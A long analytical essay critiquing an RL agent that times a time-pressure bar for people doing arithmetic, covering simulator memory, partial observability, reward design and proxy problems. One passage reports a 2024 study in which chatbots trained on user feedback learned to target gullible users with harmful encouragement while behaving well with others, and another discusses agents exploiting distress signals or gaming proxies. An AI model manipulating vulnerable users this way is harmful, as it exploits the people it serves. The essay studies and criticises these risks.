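The participants in the dataset may also have been unusually tolerant of the bar. Thirty-six participants answering 600 questions each would give 21,600 answers, close to the dataset's 21,157. The simulated user therefore seems to reflect only the people who finished and were not extreme outliers. If the bar badly upset some of the others, the regulation agent was never trained on anyone like them.

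### No memory of earlier pressure

In the published design, the simulated user's response time depends on the question, its position in the session, and what the bar is doing during that question. Because position is an input, the simulated user can get faster with practice, but its response time doesn't depend on whether or how often the bar appeared earlier.

This is strange, because Xu and Zhang attribute their results to people getting used to a bar they can anticipate, and the general simulator cannot reproduce that effect. It does not distinguish between a bar that has been there all along and one that has just appeared after a coin toss.

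It also leaves the regulation agent with almost nothing to plan. Write T(q, i, b) for the simulated time on question q at position i, where b is 1 if the bar is on and 0 if it is off. The total for a session is

T(q₁, 1, b₁) + T(q₂, 2, b₂) + T(q₃, 3, b₃) + …

Each decision about the bar appears in only one term, so the best choice is whatever makes the current answer fastest. The discount factor γ no longer matters, and neither does the end-of-session bonus, which depends on the same response times. The agent can't tailor the bar to particular questions because it doesn't observe them. If the bar speeds up the simulated user on average, the best policy is roughly to leave it on all the time.

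A made-up example shows how much difference memory would make. Suppose the bar saves 0.4 seconds on a question, but that saving shrinks by 0.05 seconds for each time the bar appeared in the last ten questions. Once the session has settled into a pattern, three schedules compare like this:

| When the bar appears | Seconds saved per question, no memory | Seconds saved per question, with memory |
|---|---|---|
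| Always | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Whenever it would speed up the current answer | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| On two questions in every five, evenly spaced | 0.16 | 0.08 |

If the simulated user has no memory, no schedule does better than the constant bar, and holding back only wastes opportunities. With memory, the constant bar slows the user down, and the schedule that skips some chances to speed the user up saves twice as much time as the one that takes every chance. An agent needs to train with a simulated user like the one in the right-hand column to learn the far-sighted timing that Xu and Zhang wanted.

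They suggest that the regulation agent probably learned in simulation that pressure makes people more anxious later in a session. That seems very unlikely, because the simulator doesn't model anxiety or keep a record of earlier pressure. If the agent does hold back from pressuring real people, the cause is probably something else, such as the practice trend in the simulated times or quirks of training.

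Xu and Zhang released their code, so this is easy to test by giving the simulator the same question at the same position, once after a long run of bars and once after none. If the code follows the published design, the two response times will be identical.

Adding memory to the design would be simple, because a count of recent bars could be one more input, but its effect would be hard to estimate from the existing data. The constant bar never varies, the hand-written rule reacts to performance, and the coin-toss group has only seven people. An experiment that deliberately varied how long the bar stayed on and off would provide better data.

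### CogReact and general models of behaviour

Xu and Zhang have had broader ambitions for the simulator from the beginning. The abstract of the first version, *Modeling Human Cognition with a Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2023), mentions generating synthetic data and designing adaptive interventions. By the time of *CogReact*, the 2025 conference version, they were describing a possible "digital twin" of human cognition in their slides.

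*CogReact* extends the tests beyond arithmetic and the progress bar to what Xu and Zhang describe as various cognitive tasks and diverse environmental influences. For each new task, researchers repeat the same four stages. They train a network to solve the task, relate the network's internal numbers to people's answers, turn the predicted times into evidence paths, and train an agent to alter those paths. A different cue requires a different input, such as a sound recording instead of pictures of a bar.

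This makes it more plausible that the approach could work outside modular arithmetic, but it does less to solve the problem of timing. A simulator can predict responses well on many tasks and still be a poor environment for learning a schedule if each response depends only on the current cue.

A general model of human behaviour could remove the need to build a new simulator for every task. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language model trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. The records include the instructions people received. In one task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and try to win as many points as possible.

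In principle, a model like this could stand in for people while a regulation agent trains. A program would write out the session so far, including each question, each answer and whether the bar was on, and the model would produce the next answer. The input would then include the history of pressure, which Xu and Zhang's simulator lacks.

Even with the history available, the model may not use it the way people do. The records in *Centaur* consist of choices, while a regulation agent that works on speed needs response times. A written note that a progress bar is on the screen may also have little in common with watching one fill up. Anyone training an agent this way would first want to know whether the model slows down, speeds up and gets used to the bar as people do, which would require some of the human experiments that the simulator was supposed to replace.

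Those experiments would also need to cover the schedules that the trained agent chooses. Training favors whatever scores best with the simulated user, so it tends to find schedules for which the simulator exaggerates the benefit of pressure. A bar that is only on or off leaves limited room for this. An agent that could also choose the wording, sound and strength of a cue would have many more ways to find a schedule that works only in simulation. The same risk applies when researchers use models of human learners to train agents that work against people, although there the simulator's mistakes would make the agent less harmful.

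## What the agent observes about the person

Real people get tired and anxious, which the simulated user never does, and they also improve with practice and change the way they do the sums. A person's *state* is everything about them at a given moment that affects how they will react to the bar. The regulation agent has no direct access to this state. It receives an observation, and it can fit its choices to the person only as well as that observation allows.

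### Eleven numbers

Written out, the regulation agent's observation is

o = (R̄, R₁, R₂, …, R₁₀)

where R̄ is the person's average response time so far and R₁ to R₁₀ are the last ten. Xu and Zhang included the average to make the agent far-sighted and the recent times to make it quick to react.

Health apps that adapt to their users involve a similar trade-off. In *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) explain that a short window of recent data picks up sudden changes but also a lot of noise, while a long window is steadier but can hide a real shift. Ten response times are a short window. If someone's times vary by 30 percent from question to question, the average of ten has a standard error of about 9.5 percent, which is enough to hide a real slowdown of 5 percent. The overall average is steadier but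 slow to change. If the last ten of a person's 80 answers each took a second longer than usual, the overall average rises by only an eighth of a second.

The agent has no data on accuracy, so it can't distinguish someone who has started guessing from someone who has got better at subtraction. It also has no data on the questions, so it can't distinguish a slow answer to a hard sum from one to an easy sum. Participants rated their anxiety only after each session of 100 questions, too late for the agent to use the ratings. They also had no way to signal that they wanted the bar to stop.

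The agent receives response times for ten questions but no record of which ones had the bar above them. Its policy is also a plain feed-forward network, which keeps nothing from one question to the next. The agent therefore cannot reliably tell whether the bar speeds up or slows down a particular person.

### Two people with the same response times

Take two invented people, one bored and one anxious. Both have averaged 5.2 seconds so far, and both have these last ten response times:

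4.8, 5.1, 5.6, 5.0, 5.9, 6.2, 5.7, 6.4, 6.1, 6.6

Suppose the agent observes the same eleven numbers for two people who are slowing down. One is bored and their mind is wandering, while the other is anxious and checks every subtraction twice. The time-pressure bar would make the bored person's next answer 0.6 seconds faster and the anxious person's 0.8 seconds slower. The policy's output depends only on the eleven numbers, so both people have the same chance of seeing the bar.

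If b is the proportion of bored people among everyone who produces these numbers, showing the bar saves an average of

0.6b − 0.8(1 − b) seconds

which is positive when b is above about 57 percent. With three bored people for every anxious one, the bar saves 0.25 seconds on average, and an agent trained on that population would learn to show it. Each anxious person would then lose 0.8 seconds every time. An agent that could tell the two apart would save 0.45 seconds on average without slowing anyone down.

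Xu and Zhang's interviews suggest that people differ in this way. One woman in their pilot study felt focused at first, but the bar made her more anxious as she grew tired. A woman in the regulation agent's group lost focus and felt anxious at first, then got used to the bar.

The technical name for this problem is *partial observability*. In a standard Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, the agent receives the whole state. In a partially observable one, it receives an observation that depends on the state but may be the same for several states. The best it can do is keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, and update it after every action a and observation o:

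new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × old belief in s

The sum runs over the person's possible previous states s and gives a predicted probability for each possible current state. Multiplying by the first factor then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely.

In the example, the belief is just b, and an agent could improve it by trying the bar and tracking what happens. Suppose both people would average 5.7 seconds without the bar, their times vary by 30 percent, and bored and anxious people are equally common. After one try, the agent would classify a person correctly about 66 percent of the time, and after ten tries, about 90 percent. But ten tries would also slow an anxious person down by a total of eight seconds and cause some distress.

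To make this possible, Xu and Zhang could have added the last ten on-or-off settings of the bar to the observation. They would also have needed a simulated user that reacts badly to the bar in some sessions and well in others, because otherwise there would have been no difference for the agent to learn.

### Adding a brain signal

Behaviour can look the same even when something measurable in the brain differs. *Sensing Cognitive Multitasking for a Brain-Based Adaptive User Interface* (Solovey, Lalooses and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which twelve people responded to messages from a robot exploring Mars, some about rocks and some about its location. The rock messages came either at every third position or unpredictably. Response times averaged 993 and 999 milliseconds, and accuracy 93 and 94 percent, with no significant difference in either. But forehead sensors that use infrared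 light to measure blood oxygen recorded different patterns over time in the two conditions.

The evidence for that difference was modest (p = 0.038, for an interaction between three factors), and a difference between averages doesn't mean a computer can classify one person at one moment. In a preliminary study with three people, Solovey and colleagues' classifier identified which of three kinds of multitasking a person was doing 53 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

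Other researchers have used brain signals to decide when to give people a cue. Kosmyna and Maes (2019), in *AttentivU*, used an EEG headband, which records electrical activity through the scalp, to calculate an engagement score

E = β / (α + θ)

where the Greek letters stand for the strength of brain waves in three frequency bands. The fastest, β, tends to rise with mental effort, and the other two with rest or drowsiness. A five-minute calibration put each wearer on their own scale from 0 to 100. When the score stayed at 30 or below for 15 seconds, a scarf vibrated against the person's chest. Szafir and Mutlu (2012), in *Pay Attention! Designing Adaptive Agents that Monitor and Improve User Engagement*, had used the same formula with a storytelling robot, which raised its voice and gestured when the listener's engagement dropped.

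Both teams tested people on what they remembered afterwards:

| Test | People | Cue timed by EEG | Cue at random times | No added cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentivU, video lectures (out of 10) | 36 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| AttentivU, live lectures (out of 10) | 12 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Robot telling a folk tale (out of 14) | 30 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

The scores favour EEG timing in every row, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing. In the AttentivU studies, the random vibrations came several minutes apart, while the EEG-timed ones could repeat within a minute if engagement stayed low. People may have remembered more just because the scarf vibrated more often. Some also noticed that the scarf behaved differently from one lecture to the next, which could have affected how hard they tried. The live-lecture study had only four people in each group, and Kosmyna and Maes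 call its results preliminary.

Szafir and Mutlu controlled the number of cues better, by matching the number of random cues to the number that the most recent person in the EEG-timed group had received. EEG timing did significantly better than no added cues (p = 0.022), but not significantly better than random timing (p = 0.118). With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit over random timing.

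An EEG score is still an observation and may not reveal a person's state. It might separate a bored person from an anxious one, if boredom lowers the score and worry does not. But neither team tested whether, when the score is high, it can distinguish someone absorbed in a task from someone absorbed in worrying about it. A regulation agent would need to make that distinction before applying pressure.

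### Inferring the state without a sensor

Researchers who design health prompts distinguish two states that an agent might try to detect. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines a *state of vulnerability* as a time when someone is susceptible to a bad health outcome, and a *state of receptivity* as a time when they are able or willing to take in and use support. Someone who is stressed while driving may be vulnerable, but that would be a bad time to send them a message. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Mechanisms of Popular Mobile Apps for Individuals With Depression* found that most of the measurements it reviewed could help detect vulnerability but not receptivity.

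Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, simulated what happens when an agent has to infer such states. Their agent sends messages encouraging a simulated user to walk. A message that suits the user's current stress level adds at most 200 steps, a generic one adds at most 50, and an unsuitable one adds none. Every message also reduces the effect of later ones, because the user gets used to them. Each unsuitable message raises the user's risk of quitting by 0.4, and the user leaves for good when the risk reaches 1, so three unsuitable messages in a row are enough to make the user quit.

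The agent gets only an estimate of whether the user is stressed, and that estimate is wrong 10 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the sensor. Agents that received the probability of stress could do significantly better than agents that received only the more likely answer. The probability lets an agent distinguish a 51 percent guess from a 95 percent guess and send a safe generic message when the estimate is close to 50 percent.

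Agents that learn by estimating the value of each action did much worse when they couldn't observe the user's habituation and risk of quitting, but policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, suffered much less. This is mildly encouraging for Xu and Zhang's agent, which was trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. But Karine and colleagues tested a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic, and they warn that versions with a critic lack the same mathematical guarantees under partial observability.

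*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) describes an agent that keeps an explicit belief about a hidden state and decides when to give a person advice. The person's engagement, θ, is the probability that they will follow the advice, which is always right. In familiar situations the person is right anyway, so advice is redundant and multiplies θ by 0.7. In unfamiliar situations the person is right only 30 percent of the time without advice, and advice that prevents a mistake raises θ.

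Five redundant pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17. If the next situation is unfamiliar, the person has a 42 percent chance of getting it right with advice, compared with 100 percent if the agent had stayed silent and kept them fully engaged.

The agent can't observe θ, but it can observe the person's mistakes. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, and the person gets an unfamiliar decision wrong despite advice. The advice is always right, so they must have ignored it. The chance of such a mistake is 7 percent if θ is 0.9 and 56 percent if it is 0.2, so the probability that the person was disengaged (θ = 0.2) rises from 50 to 89 percent. The agent can learn this much from one wrong answer because it also has a record of whether it gave advice.

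In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the person was right 91 percent of the time with this agent, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with none. In Steyvers and Mayer's wider comparison, at the same basic settings, the agent's advantage over constant advice was three percentage points. That advantage disappeared when people also made mistakes in 20 or 30 percent of familiar situations, because constant advice was then the best policy.

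Steyvers and Mayer used no data from real people. Their simulated person follows the same rules that the agent uses for planning, so the results show how much a correct model of engagement could help, but not whether people's engagement works this way. The EEG studies tested real people, but their systems reacted to the latest drop in attention and did not plan ahead.

### The sensing dilemma

A better observation could make the regulation agent gentler, but it could also make it more dangerous. The argument runs as follows:

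1. The same pressure helps people in some states and harms them in others.
2. An agent can time pressure to avoid this harm only if its observation differs between those states.
3. A designer who wants to avoid the harm therefore has a reason to add a signal of distress.
4. People are often easier to influence when they are distressed.
5. The same signal can therefore help an agent with a different reward find the moments when people are easiest to push.
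6. Collecting the signal also reveals something that many people would prefer to keep private, whatever the agent does with it.

Adding the signal can help a designer avoid harming people unknowingly, but it also intrudes on them and makes them easier to exploit.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that distressed people are easier to influence. In the trial reported in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, a fixed cutoff for distress may have picked out moments that participants did not see as opportunities to seek support. Distressed people can still ignore a prompt, and their distress can be the reason they ignore it.

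But an agent can exploit a signal even if the general claim is false, because the signal only has to predict how some people will respond, and the agent can learn the connection in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users who described personal problems. Even when only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbots learned to identify them from hints in their background descriptions that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbots gave these users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the rest.

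Another language model wrote those hints, and they described lasting traits, so the experiment is weak evidence about how easily an agent could detect a real person's temporary distress. It does show that an agent can learn to target people without being programmed to do so.

The double use is also easy to see in the health literature. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* describes the potential of prompts to "capitalize on states of vulnerability and opportunity", meaning to help people at the right time. *Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App* plans to collect phone sensor data to predict when users are likely to respond to a notification, which a company selling something would also like to predict.

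### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is to process the signal on the person's own device. Kosmyna and Maes want a real-world version of AttentivU to work this way, without storing or sharing the data, and they hope that nobody will have to use it at work or school. Local processing would solve much of the privacy problem by keeping an employer from reading the signal. It would do little to prevent exploitation, because a network as small as the regulation agent could run on the same device and use the signal there.

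Designers could also ask people how they feel. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week study with older adults, a chatbot checked whether a prompt was needed and then asked whether the person felt able and willing to do an activity later that day. It made a suggestion only if both conditions held. Asking gives people control over what they reveal, and it covers receptivity as well as vulnerability.

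Asking works well for a daily walk but badly for a question that takes five seconds. Even a rating every 30 questions would leave gaps of about two and a half minutes. People may also hide their anxiety if their boss might see the answer, and an agent can exploit an honest answer as easily as a sensor reading. A button that turns the bar off would avoid most of these problems. People could use it without explaining why, and it would need no sensor.

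The most promising option for people who don't notice their own distress, or don't feel free to press the button, is to use the signal only to stop pressure. The regulation agent would still base its choices on response times, and a separate detector could turn the bar off but never on. Xu and Zhang's proposed work timer only partly does this, because it would use a reading of the person's mental state to apply pressure as well as to remove it.

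A detector that can only cancel pressure doesn't have to be very accurate. *Enhancing learning experiences* describes an EEG system that classified emotional engagement correctly about 77 percent of the time. Suppose a distress detector were equally accurate, and the agent chose to show the bar on 100 questions, 10 of which distressed the person. The detector would cancel the bar on about 8 of those 10 and, by mistake, on about 21 of the other 90. These mistaken cancellations would slow the person down a little. If the same detector could switch pressure on, its mistakes would put pressure on people who were already distressed.

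The separation has to hold during training as well. If the agent's observation included whether the bar appeared, a cancelled bar would reveal the detector's reading, and the agent could learn to use that reading. The detector's output must therefore stay out of both the observation and the reward.

Even then, relieving pressure can serve someone else's interests. Karine and colleagues' simulated agent gains from keeping the user's risk of quitting low, because it earns no more reward once the user leaves. An employer could likewise reduce the pressure whenever workers were close to stopping, and so keep them at a tiring job for longer. To prevent this, workers would need to be able to stop the task as well as the bar.

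## What the agent is rewarded for

An agent's reward determines whether it eases the pressure to spare people or to keep them working longer. Xu and Zhang write about improving "user cognition performance", but their regulation agent's reward measures only response time.

### Two formulas for the same quantity

The reward has two parts. After each question, the agent receives

B − R

where B is the baseline response time and R is the time the person has just taken, both in seconds. (With the sign reversed, the same formula would train an agent to slow people down.) After the last question, it also receives

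(D − 0.1054) / 0.1054

where D is the overall reduction in response time, as a fraction of the baseline. The target of 0.1054 comes from the coin-toss group in the 2023 experiment.

Suppose a person answers 300 questions, the length of one day's main session in that experiment. The baseline is 4.0 seconds and the person averages 3.6, so the trial rewards add up to 300 × 0.4, or 120. The overall reduction in response time is 10 percent, just short of the target, so the end reward is about −0.05. The agent would lose the same amount of reward if the person took 0.05 seconds longer on one question.

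The end reward is small, and it also measures the same thing as the trial rewards. If S is the sum of the trial rewards, then D is S divided by 300 × 4.0, and the end reward works out as

S / 126.5 − 1

Without discounting, any schedule that maximizes S also maximizes the end reward. Xu and Zhang meant the end reward to push the agent past the best group in their earlier data, but the formula gives no bonus for reaching the target. Each second saved adds 1 to the trial rewards and 0.008 to the end reward, whether the agent is above or below the target.

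Discounting shrinks the end reward further, because it always arrives later than the trial reward for the same second. With γ at 0.99, the end reward is worth about 5 percent of its full value at the start of the session. The published formula does not scale it up to compensate. Multiplying it by about 100 would make it large enough to affect the agent's choices, and the agent would then weigh early and late answers a little more evenly.

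Xu and Zhang found that the value of the baseline, B, made little difference to the agent. That makes sense when the number of questions is fixed, because raising B by a second adds 300 to the trial rewards under every schedule. B would matter a great deal if people could leave. If answers take 4 seconds and B is 5 seconds, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every extra question, so it gains by keeping the person there. Lowering B to 3 seconds changes that reward to -1, and the agent then does best if the person gives up.

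### Speed, accuracy, skill and wellbeing

The agent's reward includes how fast someone answers arithmetic questions. It does not include how many answers they get right, how well they will do the same sums next month, or how they are coping, though "performance" could also mean any of these.

In an extreme case, the agent would get more reward for driving people to give up on the arithmetic than for getting them to do it faster. About five in six of the statements in this task are false, so a person who stops doing the sums and clicks "False" after one second will be right about 83 percent of the time. With a baseline of 4.0 seconds over 300 questions, the agent receives a reward of 900 from this person, but only 120 from a person who does the sums in 3.6 seconds.

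The participants had good reasons not to behave like this, but those reasons came from outside the agent, in the instructions and the payments. For most people the starting payment was $20 for about 25 minutes, or 1.3 cents a second, so the dollar they lost for a mistake was as much as they earned in 75 seconds. (Someone on the basic payment reached the $10 minimum after ten mistakes, which is 95 percent accuracy over 200 questions, but the main sessions gave no feedback on mistakes, so people could hardly have exploited this.)

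Xu and Zhang therefore tested an agent that pushed for speed alongside a payment scheme that rewarded accuracy. A company that used the agent on work paid by the item would keep the push for speed without the reward for accuracy.

The agent's reward reflects skill hardly any better than it reflects accuracy. The reward goes up if practice makes someone faster during the session, but not if the improvement shows only the next day. The study took each person less than half an hour, and Xu and Zhang did not test anyone again later, so it's impossible to tell whether the bar helped or hindered learning.

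One participant said that the bar motivated him to answer faster but also made him more anxious. This counts as a complete success under the agent's reward, because Xu and Zhang used the anxiety ratings they collected to evaluate the agent but not to train it.

Speed is still a reasonable reward to start with. A computer can measure it on every question without knowing the right answer, and someone who just wants to get through a lot of sums may care only about speed, which is what the agent is trained to improve. Rewarding only speed becomes a problem when other things matter too.

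### Putting a price on errors and anxiety

The obvious remedy is to subtract the other things from the reward:

(B − R) − w × errors − u × anxiety

Avoiding one error is worth w seconds, and avoiding one point of anxiety on a seven-point scale is worth u seconds.

Suppose that showing the bar on the next question would save 0.4 seconds, raise the chance of an error from 4 to 6 percent, and raise anxiety by 0.1 points. Showing it would then be worth 0.4 − 0.02w − 0.1u.

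| Price of one error (w) | Price of one point of anxiety (u) | Value of showing the bar | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | Show it |
| 10 seconds | 0 | +0.20 | Show it |
| 10 seconds | 3 seconds | −0.10 | Leave it off |
| 75 seconds | 0 | −1.10 | Leave it off |

The person reacts to the bar in the same way in every row. Only the prices differ, and they reverse the best action.

The last row weighs errors against time at the rate implied by Xu and Zhang's payments. At that rate, a rise in errors of just over half a percentage point would cancel out the 0.4-second gain. The 2023 experiment was much too small to detect such a rise, so its data can't settle whether, by the standard its participants faced, the bar was worth showing.

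The designer has to judge how much weight to give errors and anxiety relative to time, because no fact about arithmetic determines the right weights. If someone can simply redo a wrong sum, an error might count for four or five seconds, while an error in a drug dose could count for far more than 75. It's even less clear how many seconds a point of anxiety should count for, and sensible people will disagree. Leaving anxiety out of the formula is also a choice, since it gives anxiety a weight of zero.

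A weighted sum has another drawback, which is that a big enough gain in speed can pay for any amount of anxiety or any number of errors. Designers who don't want this can set a limit instead. One standard method keeps the error rate e below a limit c by adjusting the price of errors during training:

new w = max(0, old w + η(e − c))

where η is a small step size. The price rises while there are too many errors and falls once there are few enough. The designer then has to defend a tolerable error rate, which is usually easier than defending a price in seconds.

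Either method would first need a simulated user that makes more mistakes and gets more anxious under pressure, which Xu and Zhang's does not.

### Right answers now or learning for later

Other researchers have trained agents for different goals on the same task. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two sets of exercises would suit a fictional person better, such as yoga or running for someone who wants to become more flexible. For each question, an agent chose whether to provide no AI help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. An explanation might be that pilates supports flexibility.

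The reward was

(1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person gets the current question right, and d is 1 if they later get a question on the same topic right without help. With λ at 0 the agent is trained for accuracy, and with λ at 1 it is trained for learning.

Buçinca and colleagues first recorded 142 people who received the different kinds of help more or less at random, then trained the agents on those records. The test came well after the help, but its scores were already in the records, so the researchers could reward learning by crediting the score to each earlier piece of help on that topic.

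The two goals produced different behaviour, most clearly for people who scored in the lower half on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. When the AI's recommendation was right, the accuracy agent tended to show it to them. When the recommendation was wrong, the agent usually gave no help or hid it behind the button, which these people pressed only 21 percent of the time. The learning agent favoured explanations alone, which left people to work out the answer themselves. It gave similar help whether the recommendation was right or wrong, probably because the explanations were factually correct either way.

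Buçinca and colleagues then tested the agents in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. These are the results for people low in need for cognition:

| Who or what chose the help | First experiment: right with help | First experiment: right later, alone | Second experiment: right with help | Second experiment: right later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agent | 70% | 56% | 77% | 62% |
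| Learning agent | 68% | 66% | 68% | 62% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 65% | 64% | 67% | 58% |

The two experiments gave different results on whether the choice of reward affects how much people learn. In the first, people with the learning agent scored ten points higher on the later questions than those with the accuracy agent (p = 0.02). In the second, which had about 50% more people in each condition, the difference disappeared. Neither experiment found significantly more learning with the learning agent than with always showing a recommendation and explanation. Among people high in need for cognition, the choice of agent made no significant difference to learning in either experiment.

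Buçinca and colleagues point out that the second experiment gave people less to learn from, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21. That could explain the different results, but the first result could also have been a fluke, and two experiments that disagree aren't enough to tell. The study does show that learning was much harder to improve than accuracy. People answered more accurately with the accuracy agent than with the standard kind of help in both experiments and both groups of people.

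Even the accuracy result probably overstates the advantage a real system would have, because the agent's observation included whether the AI's recommendation was correct. A real system would have only a rough estimate of its own reliability. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the agent this information is unrealistic, but it matters more than they suggest. There were only two options, so whenever the recommendation was wrong, the system could have used the same information to give the right answer.

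### Counting the later cost of a prompt

Rewards can also go wrong by covering too short a period. HeartSteps is a phone-based programme that suggests walks to its users. *Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a trial of it with 91 users who had stage 1 hypertension (moderately raised blood pressure). The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps a user took in the 30 minutes after each decision about whether to send a suggestion. On this scale, going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so a few very active half-hours don't dominate the total.

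Half an hour of data can show that someone took a walk, but it's too short to show that they are getting sick of the app. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that intervening too often can burden people, get them used to the messages and eventually make them disengage. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) therefore tracks a "dosage", a number that represents the burden of earlier suggestions, so that the algorithm can account for their delayed effect.

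Here is a simple version with invented numbers. The dosage shrinks by 5 percent between one decision and the next, and each suggestion adds 1 to it. Every unit of dosage lowers the reward at each later decision by 0.01. A suggestion sent now therefore costs 0.01 at the next decision, 0.0095 at the one after, and so on. Without discounting, the total is

0.01 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.01 × 20 = 0.2

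A suggestion is worth sending if it raises the immediate reward by 0.3 but not if it raises it by 0.15, although an algorithm that considered only the next half-hour would send it in both cases.

A count of recent progress bars could play the same role for the regulation agent, provided that the simulated user also reacted to it.

But this restraint is narrower than it may seem. In HeartSteps, a burden counts only if it reduces the number of steps. If someone finds the suggestions irritating but walks just as much, the irritation doesn't lower the algorithm's reward. Similarly, a regulation agent that tracked dosage would avoid pressure that slowed people down, but not pressure that made them miserable without slowing them.

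HeartSteps researchers have considered rewards closer to what they want. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* mentions people's feelings about physical activity. It also mentions their engagement with the app, which seems a worse choice because it can rise without anyone walking more. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the reward is the user's commitment to being active on a given day. This commitment seems a better guide to lasting habits than a burst of steps.

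Measuring people can itself lower the agent's later rewards. *Active Measuring* tested algorithms in simulation, and one that always measured did best when measuring had no such effect. When it did, never measuring often worked better, at least early on.

### A reward made from theories of learning

Designers can reward an agent for the conditions that are supposed to produce a distant outcome, instead of waiting for the outcome itself. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) describes an agent rewarded this way, which decides when students may use a chatbot. The students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. For each text, the chatbot stayed locked until the agent opened it, then stayed open until the next text.

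The reward has five parts, and none of them is a test of what the students learned:

- The agent receives a large bonus when the student completes a task.
- It pays a small penalty for each five-second step.
- It earns a small bonus for variety, by opening the chatbot for a student who has not used it on any earlier text, or keeping it locked for one who has used it on all of them.
- If it opens the chatbot before the student has got anything wrong, it pays a penalty c. After one or two wrong answers, opening it earns α × t, where t is the time spent on the task in seconds. After more than two, it earns β × t.
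- If it opens the chatbot before a set time T, it pays δ × (T − t).

The fourth part comes from research on "productive failure", the idea that people learn more from an explanation if they have struggled with the problem first. The fifth part is meant to stop students from handing over their thinking too early.

An example with invented values (c = 5, α = δ = 0.05, T = 120 seconds) shows how these parts combine, leaving out the first three. After 60 seconds, opening the chatbot is worth −5 − 3 = −8 with no mistakes and 3 − 3 = 0 with one mistake. After 150 seconds and one mistake, it is worth 7.5.

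In this example, a term meant to get help to struggling students can also reward delay. Once T has passed, the value of opening the chatbot grows by 0.25 every five seconds, so the agent gains by leaving a stuck student stuck for longer unless the time penalty and discounting outweigh that growth. Rotter and colleagues tuned their settings with simulations and a seven-person pilot, so their own agent may well not do this.

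The agent was tested with 105 students, who later answered eight questions without any AI. They averaged 5.1 correct answers after using the agent, 4.0 after unlimited access to the chatbot and 5.3 after no access. Scores with the agent were significantly higher than with unlimited access (p = 0.014) and about the same as with no access (p = 0.76).

This is decent evidence that unlimited access hurt learning on this task, but much weaker evidence about the effect of timing. Students in the agent's group made an average of 2.5 requests to the chatbot, compared with 11.3 in the unlimited group, and 43 percent of the agent's group made none. The agent's group may have learned more just because they used the chatbot less. Adding a group with the same amount of access at randomly chosen times would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of less use.

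The comparison with unlimited access is also less reliable than its p-value suggests. Everyone in a workshop session was in the same condition, and there were only nine sessions, so one unusually tired or noisy group could have shifted a condition's average. Rotter and colleagues strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available, which may have made unlimited access look worse than it would be in ordinary use.

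### The proxy objection

One student in the agent's group noticed that wrong answers unlocked the chatbot and was "tempted to answer wrong purposely" to get it. The agent relied on wrong answers as a sign of struggle, but they stop being a good sign once students know their effect. Similarly, if the progress bar tended to disappear after slow answers, people who disliked it could slow down to get rid of it.

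This is an instance of a more general objection to training agents on people. Designers can't put good thinking or a satisfying day's work directly into a formula, so they have to reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. Training then reinforces whatever raises the proxy, including methods that raise it without advancing the real goal. Adding more terms to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because each new term is also a proxy.

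I find the objection's premise hard to dispute.

Even the learning measure in Buçinca and colleagues' reward tests people on similar questions within the same short study, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasts. Asking people how much they learned is no more reliable. In the second experiment, people high in need for cognition felt that they had learned more with the accuracy agent than with the learning agent, though their test scores did not differ significantly. These results show how easily a measure can differ from what it is meant to capture. The same problem applies to happiness, which an agent can optimize only through a measure, although Krzysztof Gajos, one of the researchers, told Harvard SEAS that "we can optimize for human happiness".

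An agent with a flawed proxy can still be worth using if designers limit the damage by restricting what it may do to raise that proxy. The most dependable restrictions apply to actions, because they hold however wrong the reward is. *Did we personalize?* describes one such rule, under which HeartSteps sends nothing when that is the only ethical or feasible choice. Designers could cap the regulation agent at, say, 30 bars in every 100 questions. *Personalized HeartSteps* also suggests intervening less often when there is too little evidence that intervening works, which would be a sensible default for pressure.

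Limits on outcomes are weaker because someone has to notice when the agent breaches them. If errors rise from 4 to 6 percent with the bar, a designer needs about 950 answers with it and 950 without it for the rise to be twice its standard error. One person's session of 100 questions provides too few answers, so an error limit can hold for a group while the bar makes some of its members much less accurate.

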